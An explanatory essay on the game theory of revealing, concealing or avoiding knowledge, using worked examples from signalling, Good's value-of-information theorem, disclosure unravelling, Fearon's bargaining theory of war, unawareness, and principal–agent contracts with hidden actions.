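# Revealing, concealing or avoiding knowledge to change how another agent models you

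## How one agent's model of another affects what each does

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. An agent making such a choice has to predict what the others will do, and it bases that prediction on a model of them, meaning its beliefs about what they want, can do, know and expect. A poker player folds because she thinks her opponent has the better hand. A firm stays out of a market because it thinks the incumbent can afford a price war. Both decisions depend on a belief about the other party, and they would be the same if that belief were false.

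Agents have reason to care what others believe about them, and they can often influence those beliefs. An agent can announce what it knows or can do, reveal only part of it, or hide it. It can also avoid learning something so that others will count on its ignorance. Economists and philosophers have studied all of these strategies, and they disagree about when each one benefits the agent.

### Layers of belief

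Parikh's *Levels of Knowledge, Games, and Group Action* distinguishes what an agent knows, what others believe it knows, and what it believes they believe, using the example of a pedestrian crossing a street as a car approaches. If both keep going, the pedestrian gets −100 and the motorist −10. If the pedestrian goes and the motorist stops, the pedestrian gets 1 and the motorist 0. If the pedestrian waits and the motorist drives on, the pedestrian gets 0 and the motorist 1. If both wait, both get 0. Because a crash is ten times worse for the pedestrian, a motorist who knows that the pedestrian has seen the car can drive on and bully the pedestrian into waiting. But a pedestrian who has not seen the car will keep walking, so the motorist does best to stop. Parikh observes that pedestrians in cities such as Boston and Naples therefore pretend not to notice the car.

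The pedestrian knows about the car all along, and the pretence changes only the motorist's belief about that knowledge. The pedestrian's belief about the motorist's belief also matters, because a pedestrian who steps out while unsure that the pretence has worked risks 100 to gain 1. The motorist can defeat the pretence by sounding the horn, which makes the car *common knowledge*: both know of it, both know that both know, and so on without end.

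Sometimes an agent wants one layer of knowledge but not the next. In another of Parikh's examples, Bob wants Ann to hear about a talk he is giving, and he wants to be sure that she has heard. He does not want her to know that he is sure, because then she would feel she had to come. Telling her himself would create common knowledge, so he might get a student to mention the talk without saying who sent the message. The exact layer starts to matter when people's interests diverge. If two people both want somebody to collect the children at four, for example, the extra layers do no harm and a phone call is fine.

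### The holder and the rival

A game with two agents is enough to state most of the arguments about revealing and concealing. One agent, the *holder*, may or may not have some capability. The other, the *rival*, decides whether to challenge it. A *capability* here means an action open to an agent, or knowledge that makes such an action possible. One word can cover both because Gossner (2010), in *Ability and knowledge*, proved ability and knowledge formally equivalent. A better-informed player has more strategies, because it can act differently in situations that it could not tell apart before. Conversely, whenever a player has more strategies in one game than in another, the difference can be modelled as extra information.

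What the holder privately knows about itself, in this case whether it is capable, is its *type*. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Capable holder | holder 3, rival 0 | holder 1, rival −4 |
| Incapable holder | holder 3, rival 0 | holder −1, rival 2 |

Capable and incapable holders both want the rival not to challenge them. The rival wants to challenge only an incapable holder, but it cannot see which type it is facing.

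Let *p* be the probability the rival assigns to the holder being capable. If the rival challenges, its expected payoff is −4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 6*p*. If it holds back, it gets 0. So it challenges when *p* is below 1/3 and holds back when *p* is above 1/3. At exactly 1/3 it is indifferent, and we can harmlessly assume it holds back.

Now suppose that one holder in five is capable and that this is common knowledge, so the rival starts with a prior (its probability before any evidence) of 0.2. Challenging has an expected payoff of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the rival challenges every holder. The incapable holder gets −1, the same as it would get from a rival that knew the truth. The capable holder gets 1, but would get 3 from such a rival. It loses 2 because the rival does not recognise it. The rival also loses 4 each time it challenges a capable holder, so both would gain if the capable holder could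 make itself recognisable. But the incapable holder would gain 4 if the rival took it for capable. That is twice what the capable holder would gain from being recognised, so the incapable holder has the stronger motive to claim to be capable.

A rational rival revises *p* by *Bayes' rule*, which multiplies the odds that the holder is capable by how many times more likely the evidence is to come from a capable holder than from an incapable one. The rival starts at odds of 1 to 4 and holds back once they reach 1 to 2. To change the rival's decision, the holder therefore needs evidence at least twice as likely to come from a capable holder as from an incapable one.

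Some kinds of evidence reach that threshold more easily than others. An *unsupported claim*, or cheap talk, places no burden on the sender, and nobody can check it. If both types would make the claim, it leaves *p* at 0.2. *Verifiable disclosure* means showing evidence that an agent of another type could not show, such as a public demonstration of the capability, which raises *p* to 1. A *costly signal* is an act that is more burdensome for some types than for others, so the rival can infer something from the sender's willingness to do it.

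How the rival reads a message depends on which types it expects to send it, and each type decides what to send by guessing how the rival will read it. Game theorists handle this circularity with the idea of an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies and beliefs in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy and the beliefs fit the strategies. For example, if every capable holder demonstrates its capability, the rival must put the chance that a silent holder is capable at zero rather than 0.2.

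### Free information and the lone decision maker

When nobody else reacts to what an agent knows, the standard view is that the agent should always want more information, provided it is free. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the reasoning with a race between two horses, A and B, which are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so each bet loses 50 cents on average and it is best not to bet. If a free, accurate weather forecast is available, this changes. Rain and sun are equally likely, and A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, while B has a 3/4 chance in the sun. An agent who hears the forecast first can bet on A if it predicts rain and on B if it predicts sun, and expects to make 25 cents either way.

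The statistician I. J. Good gave the general proof in 1967, for any agent that maximises expected utility (the average value of an act's outcomes, each weighted by its probability). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, goes through the proof and through its forerunners, which include an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Let A₁, A₂ and so on be the available acts, let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of a free observation, and write EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ) for the expected utility of an act once the agent has seen result Eₖ. The two plans are then worth:

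Choose now: maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) · EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

Look first, then choose: Σₖ P(Eₖ) · maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ | Eₖ)

An agent that chooses now must pick a single act to cover every possible result, while an agent that looks first can pick a different act for each result. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes the comparison as one between the maximum of an average and the average of the maxima, and the maximum of an average is never the greater of the two. Looking cannot lower the agent's expected payoff, because the agent can ignore what it learns and do what it would have done without looking. It can still be unlucky and learn something misleading. Looking is strictly better unless a single act is best whatever the result.

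The theorem covers the rival as long as the holder's type is just a fact about the world and the holder does nothing in response. With a prior of 0.2 and no evidence, the rival expects 0.8. With a free test that identifies the type without error, it challenges only when the holder is incapable, so it expects 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. With a test that is right 75% of the time for either type, it expects 1.0, because a "capable" result raises *p* to about 0.43 and the rival holds back, while an "incapable" result lowers *p* to about 0.08 and the rival challenges. A test that is right only 60% of the time makes no difference. Even a "capable" result raises *p* only to about 0.27, so the rival challenges regardless and still expects 0.8.

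In *Comparison of Experiments*, David Blackwell (1951) had asked the broader question of when one test is better than another for every purpose. He counts one test as more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a user of the first can achieve any pattern of expected losses that a user of the second can. Adding noise never makes a test more informative. If a clerk reverses the result of the test that is right three times in four, at random three times in ten, the output is right six times in ten and is no more useful for any decision. For questions with two possible answers, such as the holder's type, Blackwell also proved the converse, that if one test is more informative than another, some way of adding noise to the better test reproduces the worse one.

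The result holds only if the observation is really free and doesn't spoil anything the agent values (Schwarz's example is a plot summary that names the villain of a crime novel). The agent must also be certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly. Neth shows that an agent that gives some probability to revising incorrectly can be rationally required to turn down free information, even if it would in fact have revised correctly. These objections are reasonable, but they concern the agent's own mind and tastes, and the assumption that matters most for the holder and the rival is about other agents.

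### When others react to what an agent knows

In another of Schwarz's counterexamples, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes a person would pick without evidence, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Unknown to the psychologist, a bystander offers her a note that is 90 per cent likely to name the box with the dollar. She can expect the full dollar if she leaves the note unread, but only 90 cents if she reads it, because she will then follow it. (Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, on which an agent ranks its acts by what they would bring about.) She does better without the note, even though it is free and probably true, because the psychologist has already acted on a model of her as uninformed.

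Good's proof holds the probabilities of the states fixed while the agent decides whether to look. In a game, though, the state includes what the other players will do, and they may act differently once they know that the agent is better informed. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) attribute the failure of Blackwell's result in games partly to the fact that all the players react when one player's information changes. They add that the informed player cannot credibly ignore what it has learned. A lone decision maker can ignore information, but the other players in a game know that the informed player will act on it, even if it would rather not, and they plan accordingly. A firm can therefore lose profit by seeing a competitor's output before it sets its own.

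Whether information helps or harms players depends on the game. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, constructed examples of nearly every pattern: information that helps all the players, only the one who receives it, only the one who does not, or neither. The only games they found to be free of the surprising patterns were zero-sum games (where one player's gain is the other's loss) in which the players share common beliefs. In *Positive value of information in games* (2003), the same four economists described a general class of games in which every player benefits from more information, with Blackwell's lone decision maker as a special case. By contrast, Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, found games with a unique equilibrium in which the better-informed player earns less than the worse-informed one.

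Economists usually show that information can harm a player by comparing the equilibria of two different games, one with the player informed and one without. In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) argued that both situations belong inside a single larger game, and showed that if only one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off at equilibrium. This suggests that the harm in the usual examples comes from what other players believe about who has the information, rather than from the information itself. Parikh's pedestrian, for example, benefits from seeing the car but is harmed by the motorist's knowing that he has seen it.

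### The holder's options

For the holder this means that learning something and letting the rival find out are separate decisions, each with its own consequences. Its options are roughly these:

- Reveal the capability, either by demonstrating it or by claiming it and hoping for belief.
- Conceal it, and accept a challenge that the rival might not have made had it known.
- Disclose in part, for example by showing that the capability exists without showing how it works.
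- Stay ignorant of whether it has the capability, and let the rival know that it has not found out.
- Fix a policy before learning its type, such as a rule to demonstrate whatever it turns out to have. If the holder cannot revise the choice later, it has made a *commitment*.

Which of these is better for a holder depends a good deal on the rival's prior belief that the holder is capable. With a prior of 0.2, holders get −0.6 on average. If the rival could see every holder's type, the average would rise to −0.2, and only the capable holders would gain. With a prior of 0.4, the rival holds back from everyone and every holder gets 3. If the rival could see their types, the capable holders would still get 3, but the incapable ones would get −1 and the average would drop to 0.6. A holder that does not yet know its own type should therefore want the rival to see types when the prior is 0.2, but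 not when it is 0.4.

Apart from the prior, the disagreements over what the holder should do come down to whether the rival will believe a disclosure, what it will infer from silence, and what the holder loses by disclosing. Belief is a problem because, given the payoffs, an incapable holder wants the rival to think it capable even more than a capable one does. A rival that understands this will discount any evidence that both types could produce equally well.

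Silence is a problem because the rival can also draw conclusions from it. Suppose again that the prior is 0.4, so a rival with no evidence holds back. If more than a quarter of capable holders demonstrate what they have, a rival that reasons perfectly will lower its estimate for the silent ones below 1/3 and start to challenge them, including capable holders that had a good reason to keep quiet. Whether actual people read silence this way is a question for experiments.

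A rival can learn from a demonstration how to counter or copy the capability, and the payoffs so far leave out the advantage the holder would lose as a result. They do show the most a capable holder should give up to be recognized. At a prior of 0.2, recognition is worth 2 to the holder, so if it would lose more than 2 by demonstrating, it should not demonstrate and should accept the challenge, even though the demonstration would have convinced the rival.

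## The case for revealing what one knows or can do

The most familiar argument for disclosure comes from deterrence. A capability deters a rival only if the rival knows about it and expects to suffer from it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has secretly built a Doomsday Machine that would automatically respond to any American nuclear attack by killing everything on the planet. The Soviet ambassador reveals this only after a rogue American general has launched an attack. Dr. Strangelove objects that the machine can't deter anyone if it is kept secret.

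Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the scene to separate military from political effectiveness. The machine guaranteed retaliation, so it worked as a weapon, but it could not restrain an attacker who had never heard of it. Secrecy did nothing to help it function, so the Soviet Union would have lost nothing by revealing it. (Many real capabilities are harder to reveal, because an opponent that understands them can counter them.)

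The holder in the running example is in a similar position when the rival's prior is 0.2. A capable holder that demonstrates in time gets 3 instead of 1 and spares the rival a loss of 4, so the rival benefits more than the holder does. A demonstration during the challenge would come too late to help either of them. The holder gains more from disclosure when a challenge would be worse for it. If using the capability would also destroy the holder, giving it a payoff of −100 instead of 1, demonstrating it in time would be worth 103.

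This argument supports proving a capability more than merely announcing it. In the film, an American general dismisses the machine as a trick, and Green and Long expect real adversaries to disbelieve unsupported claims in the same way. The argument also applies to holders with something impressive to show. Holders with less to show can come under pressure to disclose too, because rivals draw conclusions from their silence.

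### Unravelling

Suppose capability comes in four equally likely levels, from 1 to 4, and a holder can prove its level without losing anything. The rival now concedes an amount equal to the level it expects, instead of deciding whether to challenge. A holder it believes to be at level 3 therefore gets 3.

If no holder proves anything, the rival expects a level of 2.5 and concedes 2.5 to everyone. Holders at levels 3 and 4 get more by proving their level, so they disclose. The rival can then infer that a silent holder is at level 1 or 2, and concedes only 1.5 to anyone who stays silent. Holders at level 2 now get more by disclosing too. That leaves holders at level 1, who get 1 whether they disclose or not.

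| Levels still silent | What silence is worth | Levels that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 3 and 4 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Economists call this process *unravelling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, illustrate it with health inspectors who grade restaurants from A to F. An A restaurant will put its grade in the window, so customers can tell that a restaurant without a grade in the window did not get an A. A B restaurant then wants to distinguish itself from the C restaurants, and so on down to F, which has nothing to gain from showing its grade. Halpern and Piermont note that economists have used such reasoning to argue that firms will make many financial disclosures voluntarily, so regulators need not require them.

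Vague evidence does not help a holder seem better than it is. *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2021) describes a seller who can certify that a product's quality lies in a range. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts had shown in 1986 that this game has a single equilibrium, in which the buyer always assumes the worst quality in the range and the seller always certifies a range whose lowest value is the true quality. A holder that proves only that it is "at least level 2" is therefore treated as level 2.

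Equilibrium analysis assumes that each side already predicts the other correctly. Heifetz and colleagues reach the same result without that assumption by letting the players reason in rounds, discarding strategies that no longer make sense in each one. The players must be cautious, giving some probability to everything the other side might still do. Without this caution, a buyer could assume the best about a vague certificate and buy too much. The players must also reason through enough rounds. If a rival realises that levels 3 and 4 will disclose but thinks no further, it concedes 1.5 to a silent holder, and level 1 gains by staying silent.

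Unravelling does not make holders better off on average. If all of them stay silent, each gets 2.5. If they all disclose, they get 1, 2, 3 and 4, which also averages 2.5. Level 4 gains 1.5 and level 3 gains 0.5, while level 2 loses 0.5 and level 1 loses 1.5. Level 2 discloses only because stronger holders' disclosures have made silence worse, and it would prefer that nobody could prove their level. If proving a level reduced the holder's payoff by 0.3, levels 2, 3 and 4 would still do it, and the average would fall to about 2.28. So a holder that already knows it is strong has a good reason to want proof to be possible, but a holder that does not yet know its level has no such reason.

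The argument needs a number of assumptions:

- Every level has evidence that proves it exactly, and no other level can forge that evidence.
- Showing the evidence costs little or nothing.
- Every holder wants the rival to think it more capable, and gains whenever the rival's estimate rises.
- The rival knows that the holder has the evidence, so it can tell that silence is a choice.
- The rival draws the right conclusion from silence, and the holder expects it to.
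- The rival knows what kinds of evidence the holder could have shown.

The original game between the holder and the rival violates the third assumption, because the rival has only two responses. With a prior of 0.4, the rival holds back from everyone as long as nobody demonstrates anything. A capable holder then already gets its maximum payoff of 3, so universal silence is an equilibrium. Disclosure by all capable holders is also an equilibrium, because a rival that expects them to demonstrate will challenge any holder that stays silent, and a capable holder must then demonstrate to keep its 3. Both equilibria are consistent with perfect reasoning, so whether a capable holder can safely stay silent depends on what the rival expects.

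### When the holder may have no proof

A rival often cannot tell whether a silent agent is hiding evidence or has none. Ronald Dye in 1985, and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon in 1988, studied this problem for investors who do not know whether a company's silent manager is withholding bad news or has no news.

In the same four-level example, if only half of the holders at each level have proof and the rival cannot see which ones, there are eight equally likely cases, since each level comes with or without proof. Holders at levels 3 and 4 that have proof will show it. The remaining six cases are silent, with levels 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, so silence is worth their average, 13/6, or about 2.17. A level 2 holder with proof would get only 2 by showing it, so it keeps quiet, and the unravelling stops at level 3.

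A level 1 holder gains from this, getting 2.17 instead of 1. Strong holders that cannot prove their strength lose. A level 4 holder without proof, for example, also gets 2.17, little more than half of what it would get if the rival knew its strength.

The unravelling goes further when more holders have proof. When more than two thirds of holders at each level have it, so few strong holders are silent for lack of proof that silence is worth less than 2, and holders at level 2 who have proof disclose it. A rival that wants to learn more could therefore try to make proof easier to obtain, for example by offering every holder an inspection. A holder that declined could no longer claim that it was unable to show its level.

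### Private information and avoidable conflict

In these examples, the holder gains because the rival concedes more. But disclosure can also prevent a conflict that harms both sides. Wars destroy lives and money, so both sides could do better by agreeing at the start to whatever division they expect the war to produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) built a theory of war around the question of what stops rational leaders from finding such an agreement, and why disclosure so often fails to prevent war.

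Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A *c*_A and B *c*_B. State A expects *p* − *c*_A from fighting, and state B expects 1 − *p* − *c*_B. Both states do better than they would expect to do by fighting if A's share of the prize is between *p* − *c*_A and *p* + *c*_B. Fearon calls this interval the *bargaining range*. It always exists if fighting is costly, the states can divide the prize as finely as they like, and neither state is risk-seeking.

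Fearon's own illustration uses a prize of $100 and costs of $20 each. With costs of 10 each, and a holder that would win with probability 0.5 if it is weak and 0.8 if it is strong, the figures are:

| | Holder expects from conflict | Rival expects from conflict | Holder's share in a settlement both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak holder | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| Strong holder | 70 | 10 | 70 to 90 |

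A rival that believes the holder is weak will concede at most 60, but a strong holder will accept no less than 70. They therefore fight, and together lose 20 that they could have shared.

Fearon thinks it is incomplete to explain a war, as many historians do, by saying that the two sides disagreed about their relative strength. Following the game theorist John Harsanyi, he holds that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so rational leaders disagree only when one side knows something the other does not. If they shared that information, they would agree on their chances and see that a settlement was available. Sharing information would also reveal a settlement when they agree on their chances but one side does not know how much the other is willing to suffer. Fearon argues that in both cases a theory of war has to explain why the better-informed side did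 not disclose what it knew.

Part of the answer is who would gain from the disclosure, which depends on who sets the terms. Suppose the rival makes a final offer and believes one holder in five is strong. If it offers 70, every holder accepts and the rival keeps 30. If it offers 40, a weak holder accepts and the rival keeps 60, but a strong holder fights and the rival gets 10. The low offer is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 on average, so a rational rival makes it and accepts a one in five risk of conflict. It would offer 70 only if it thought at least 60% of holders were strong.

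If the strong holder proves its strength, the rival raises its offer to 70, which is just enough to prevent a fight. The holder gets what it expected from fighting, and the rival gets 30 instead of 10, so all of the savings from avoiding the fight go to the rival.

If the holder makes the final demand, the savings go to the holder instead. A rival that cannot tell the two types apart expects 34 from conflict, so it will concede at most 66. If it always gave in to larger demands, weak holders would make them too. A strong holder would rather fight for 70 than accept 66. If it can prove its strength, it can demand 90, and the rival accepts because it would get no more than 10 by fighting.

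| Outcome for a strong holder and its rival | Holder | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 70 | 10 |
| Proof, rival makes the offer | 70 | 30 |
| Proof, holder makes the demand | 90 | 10 |
| Proof, equal split of the savings | 80 | 20 |

Fearon writes that both sides could gain by sharing information. Their combined payoff could rise, but in his formal model the uninformed state sets the terms, so a strong holder gains nothing by proving its strength. Even a slight disadvantage from disclosing would keep it silent. The holder has more reason to disclose when it has some bargaining power and can expect part of the 20. A weak holder never has a reason to want proof. If the rival thought most holders were strong and offered everyone 70, proof by the strong ones would cut the weak holder's share to 40.

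Fearon argues that states sometimes stay silent when they would gain by disclosing what they can do, because they also have reasons to bluff and because proving what they can do may reveal how they plan to fight. He thinks such proof would have revealed Japan's plans before its war with Russia in 1904.

It is also unclear how many wars better information would prevent. Fearon admits that he knows of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own military chances because an adversary refused to back down, although leaders often revise their views of an adversary's willingness to fight. He suggests that the limits of human reasoning may cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do, in which case disclosure would not settle them. *War Is in the Error Term* argues instead that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular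 war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example of the rival's low offer, the same uncertainty and the same offer lead to peace four times in five, and to war when the holder happens to be strong.

Fearon's theory also describes wars that disclosure cannot prevent, because neither side has any secrets. Suppose the prize is worth 100 a year, the holder's chance of winning will rise from 0.5 this year to 0.8 next year, and each side values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's. If the rival fights now, it expects a total of 490. If it waits, the most it can expect from the holder is the whole prize this year and about 19 a year after that, worth about 271 in total. The holder would like to promise better terms, but it will have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger, so the rival attacks now.

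In that situation, revealing that it was about to become stronger would be dangerous for the holder, because a rival that expected the holder's chance to stay at 0.5 would have accepted a settlement. So the deterrence argument covers capabilities the holder can already use, but can fail badly for those still in development. Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away or limiting some of its new strength, which would make the news less alarming.

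### Announcing what the other side has never considered

In the cases so far, the rival knew what the holder might be able to do and was unsure only whether the holder could do it. Sometimes the possibility has never occurred to the rival. Game theorists call this *unawareness* and distinguish it from assigning the possibility a probability of zero.

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2012), in *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior*, explain the difference with two people who each choose a concert without seeing the other's choice. If both go to hear Bach, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both go to hear Stravinsky, the first gets 1 and the second gets 3. If one goes to each, both get 0. There is also a Mozart concert, which the second person would prefer no matter where the first went, and if both attended it, the first would get 2 and the second 6. But the second person has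 never heard of it, and the first has to decide whether to mention it.

If the first person mentions the Mozart concert, both will go to it and the first will get 2. If the first person says nothing, the second sees an ordinary choice between Bach and Stravinsky and might go to either. The first person could then get 3, but could also get nothing. Keeping quiet is worth the risk only if the chance that the second will choose Bach is more than two in three.

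Heifetz and colleagues compare this with a version in which the second person knows about the Mozart concert but can get there only by borrowing the first person's car. If the first person refuses to lend it, the second can reason that someone who gave up a sure 2 must be hoping for 3, and so must be going to hear Bach. The second then goes to hear Bach too, and the first gets 3. The second person can infer this from the refusal because they know the first could have lent the car, whereas they could infer nothing from the first person's silence about a concert they didn't know existed.

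An announcement can also fail because the listener has no suitable way to interpret it. In another of their examples, an expert advises a decision maker on which of two policies to adopt. Their interests coincide, and the expert would suffer badly for lying. The second policy is better only in circumstances that the decision maker has never imagined, and the expert can say only "policy two". If the decision maker had thought of those circumstances and dismissed them, she would now conclude that they had come about after all, and follow the advice. Because she has never thought of them, she concludes that the expert is behaving irrationally and ignores the advice. She might also ignore it for some other reason she invents, such as a conflict of interest. A holder of a truly new capability therefore has to explain what it is as well as show that it exists.

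The listener will also ask why the speaker brought the matter up. *Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty* (Ozbay, 2007) studies games in which an announcer can point out possibilities to a decision maker before she acts. In the form of equilibrium it uses, the decision maker reasons about the announcer's motives. When Heifetz and colleagues applied their cautious reasoning to Ozbay's game, they got the same prediction. They add that caution rules out the mistake of telling someone about an action one wants them to avoid, in the confidence that they will not take it.

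Unawareness can stop unravelling, because a listener who doesn't know that some evidence could exist won't be suspicious when it is missing. A customer who has never heard of restaurant grades learns nothing from an empty window. Halpern and Piermont point out that showing such a customer a grade also reveals that grades exist, and that the owner has to guess how the customer will interpret it. An owner whose restaurant got a B, which is better than average, may prefer to hide it if they think customers will assume that the only possible results are pass and fail.

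Heifetz and colleagues (2021) work through a case with two dimensions of quality. The buyer knows that a product can be low or high on the first dimension. The second is a special feature that the buyer has never heard of, which makes a high product better and a low one worse. Suppose a fully informed buyer would want 1 unit of a low product with the feature, 2 of a low one without it, 3 of a high one without it and 4 of a high one with it. Unravelling still occurs on the first dimension, so the buyer always learns whether the product is low or high. A seller of a high product with the feature will mention it and sell 4 units instead of 3. A seller of a low product with the feature will keep quiet about it and sell 2 units instead of 1. If the buyer had known that the feature was possible, they would have inferred from the seller's silence that the low product had it.

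*Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) considers a principal who offers contracts to an agent without knowing the agent's costs. If the principal is unaware only that costs could be unusually low, no type of agent mentions it. A low-cost agent has a motive to stay silent because it can take a contract meant for a higher-cost agent and keep the difference.

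Nothing therefore forces a holder to disclose a capability that its rival has never imagined. The deterrence argument for disclosure still fully applies, because the rival will challenge as if the capability did not exist. Once one holder reveals it, the rival will start to wonder whether others have it too, and to take their silence as a sign that they don't.

The rival may also hear of the possibility from someone else. Heifetz and colleagues describe work by Schipper and Woo on election campaigns in which voters are unaware of some issues and uncertain about the candidates' positions. When candidates compete and can aim messages at individual voters, the result is the same as if the voters had known everything, because one candidate has a reason to bring up what another would rather not mention. The result depends on competition if voters are unaware of an issue, but not if they are merely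 uncertain.

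## The case for concealing or revealing selectively

The deterrence argument for disclosure works best for capabilities that a rival cannot counter, like the Doomsday Machine. For most other capabilities, the holder has to weigh how much a demonstration would frighten the rival against how much it would help the rival prepare a defence.

Suppose the rival's prior is 0.2, and that a demonstration enables the rival to build a defence that works with probability *q*. If the defence works, a challenge turns out as it would against an incapable holder, so the holder gets −1 and the rival gets 2. If it fails, the holder gets 1 and the rival −4, as before. After a demonstration, a challenge is therefore worth:

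To the rival: 2*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 6*q* − 4

To the holder: −*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 − 2*q*

The rival challenges when *q* exceeds 2/3. A holder that conceals gets 1, because at this prior the rival challenges everyone but brings no defence.

| Chance that the defence works | Rival's response to a demonstration | Holder gets by revealing | Holder gets by concealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | holds back | 3 | 1 |
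| 0.6 | holds back | 3 | 1 |
| 0.7 | challenges | −0.4 | 1 |
| 0.9 | challenges | −0.8 | 1 |

Revealing helps the holder only if the rival's defence works less than 2/3 of the time, and the change at that point is sudden. If the defence works six times in ten, revealing does the holder no harm, because the rival still prefers not to take the risk. At seven times in ten, the holder is worse off than if it had kept quiet.

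The holder usually has to guess how good the defence will be. Suppose it thinks a demonstration will lead to a defence that works either 30% of the time, which makes revealing worth 3, or 90% of the time, which makes it worth −0.8. It should then reveal only if it gives the weaker defence a probability above about 0.47. If the rival has to spend 1 to build the defence, it will do so only when *q* exceeds 5/6. If it has to spend more than 2, even a perfect defence isn't worth building.

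The simplest argument for partial disclosure follows from the same figures. Suppose a rival that learns how the capability works can build a defence with *q* = 0.9, but a rival that learns only that the capability exists can reach at most 0.5. A holder that proves the capability exists and keeps its workings secret gets 3, while one that explains everything gets −0.8. This requires the holder to prove the capability exists without revealing how it works, which is often hard.

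Secrecy also tends to end when a holder is challenged, because using its capability to meet the challenge reveals it. Over two encounters with *q* = 0.9, a holder that conceals at first gets 1 and then −0.8, for a total of 0.2. One that reveals at the start gets a total of −1.6, so concealing is still better, but only because of the first encounter.

When revealing a capability could help others counter it, silence is weaker evidence of incapability, because a capable agent may also stay silent to protect what it has. This is one way unravelling can stop.

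### Hiding a cheap way to do a job

An agent facing a rival wants to look strong, even when it can't safely reveal why it is strong. Other agents gain by looking weaker than they are. For example, a builder who can finish a job in a week may prefer the client to think it takes a month. Economists study relationships like the one between client and builder as *principal–agent problems*, in which a principal hires an agent, cannot watch the agent work, and has to base the agent's pay on results.

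The standard model assumes that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, instead let the agent choose which actions the principal believes it has. The principal assumes the disclosed actions are the complete list and designs the contract that would earn her the most if that were true. The agent then does what she expects. Because she sees over time how often each outcome occurs, the agent has to deliver the results of any action it claims to have. She may or may not be able to check what the action costs the agent.

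Suppose the agent can do a job that is worth 1 to the principal and costs the agent 0.4. The surplus, the job's value minus its cost, is 0.6. A principal who knows the agent's cost pays 0.4, just enough to make the agent willing, and keeps the whole surplus.

Now suppose she believes that the job costs the agent 1. She expects to pay 1, so she is indifferent between hiring the agent and doing without it. Deng and Li assume that she breaks such ties in the agent's favour, so she hires it. The agent receives 1, spends 0.4 and keeps the whole surplus of 0.6. The tie-breaking assumption matters little, because an agent that claimed a cost of 0.99 would still keep 0.59.

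Deng and Li prove that the agent can always do this if the principal cannot check costs. The agent needs to disclose only two actions, doing nothing and the action with the largest surplus, and to inflate the second action's cost until it equals the expected reward.

The agent could not achieve this by talk alone. Deng and Li treat their model as the end point of repeated dealings, in which a developer hides a faster way of working, or a salesperson deliberately underperforms, until the principal's beliefs settle. An agent that wants to pass for one with a cost of 1 has to turn down every offer below 1. Each time it refuses 0.7, for example, it loses 0.3, and the model leaves out these losses from the period before the principal is convinced.

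### When the principal can check costs

If the principal can audit costs, an agent that claims to spend 1 has to spend 1, so it gains nothing from the claim. But it can still hide its best method and use a wasteful one.

Suppose the agent can also do a half-hearted version of the job, which succeeds half the time and costs 0.2. It shows the principal this version and a wasteful way of doing the full job that costs 0.55, but hides the way that costs 0.4. The principal pays only for success. She has to pay 0.4 per success to get the half-hearted version, so she makes 0.6 half the time, or 0.3 on average. She has to pay 0.7 to get the full job, because the agent must spend another 0.35 to raise its chance of being paid from one half to one. That also leaves her with 0.3. If she settles this tie in the agent's favour too, she pays 0.7, and the agent keeps 0.15 after spending 0.55.

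The agent can do better by disclosing a range of versions, with costs that rise in a way that earns the principal no more from any cheaper contract than from a generous one. In this example, the best range gives the agent 0.6/*e*, or about 0.22, where *e* is about 2.718.

| | Agent keeps | Principal keeps | Wasted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal knows every action | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Principal cannot check costs | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
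| Principal checks costs, agent discloses two versions | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Principal checks costs, agent discloses the best range | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Deng and Li prove that an agent with verifiable costs can always get at least 1/*e* (about 37%) of the largest surplus available. No higher guarantee is possible, because in cases like this one the agent gets exactly that fraction.

The principal has no such protection. For jobs that either succeed or fail, Deng and Li show that she never earns more than she would with full knowledge, and that her share of the surplus can be as close to zero as one likes. She is safer when the agent's useful actions are similar in value. If the most valuable of these is worth at most ten times the least valuable, they show that she gets at least 7% of the largest surplus.

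A principal who audits costs limits what the agent can take, but also gives the agent a reason to waste effort that it would not have if the principal could check nothing. Even so, their combined payoff is sometimes higher than with a fully informed principal, because a fully informed one may offer terms that lead the agent to do too little.

### A principal who suspects

Deng and Li assume that the principal never wonders whether the agent has shown her everything. This assumption is strong, and relaxing it changes the results a good deal.

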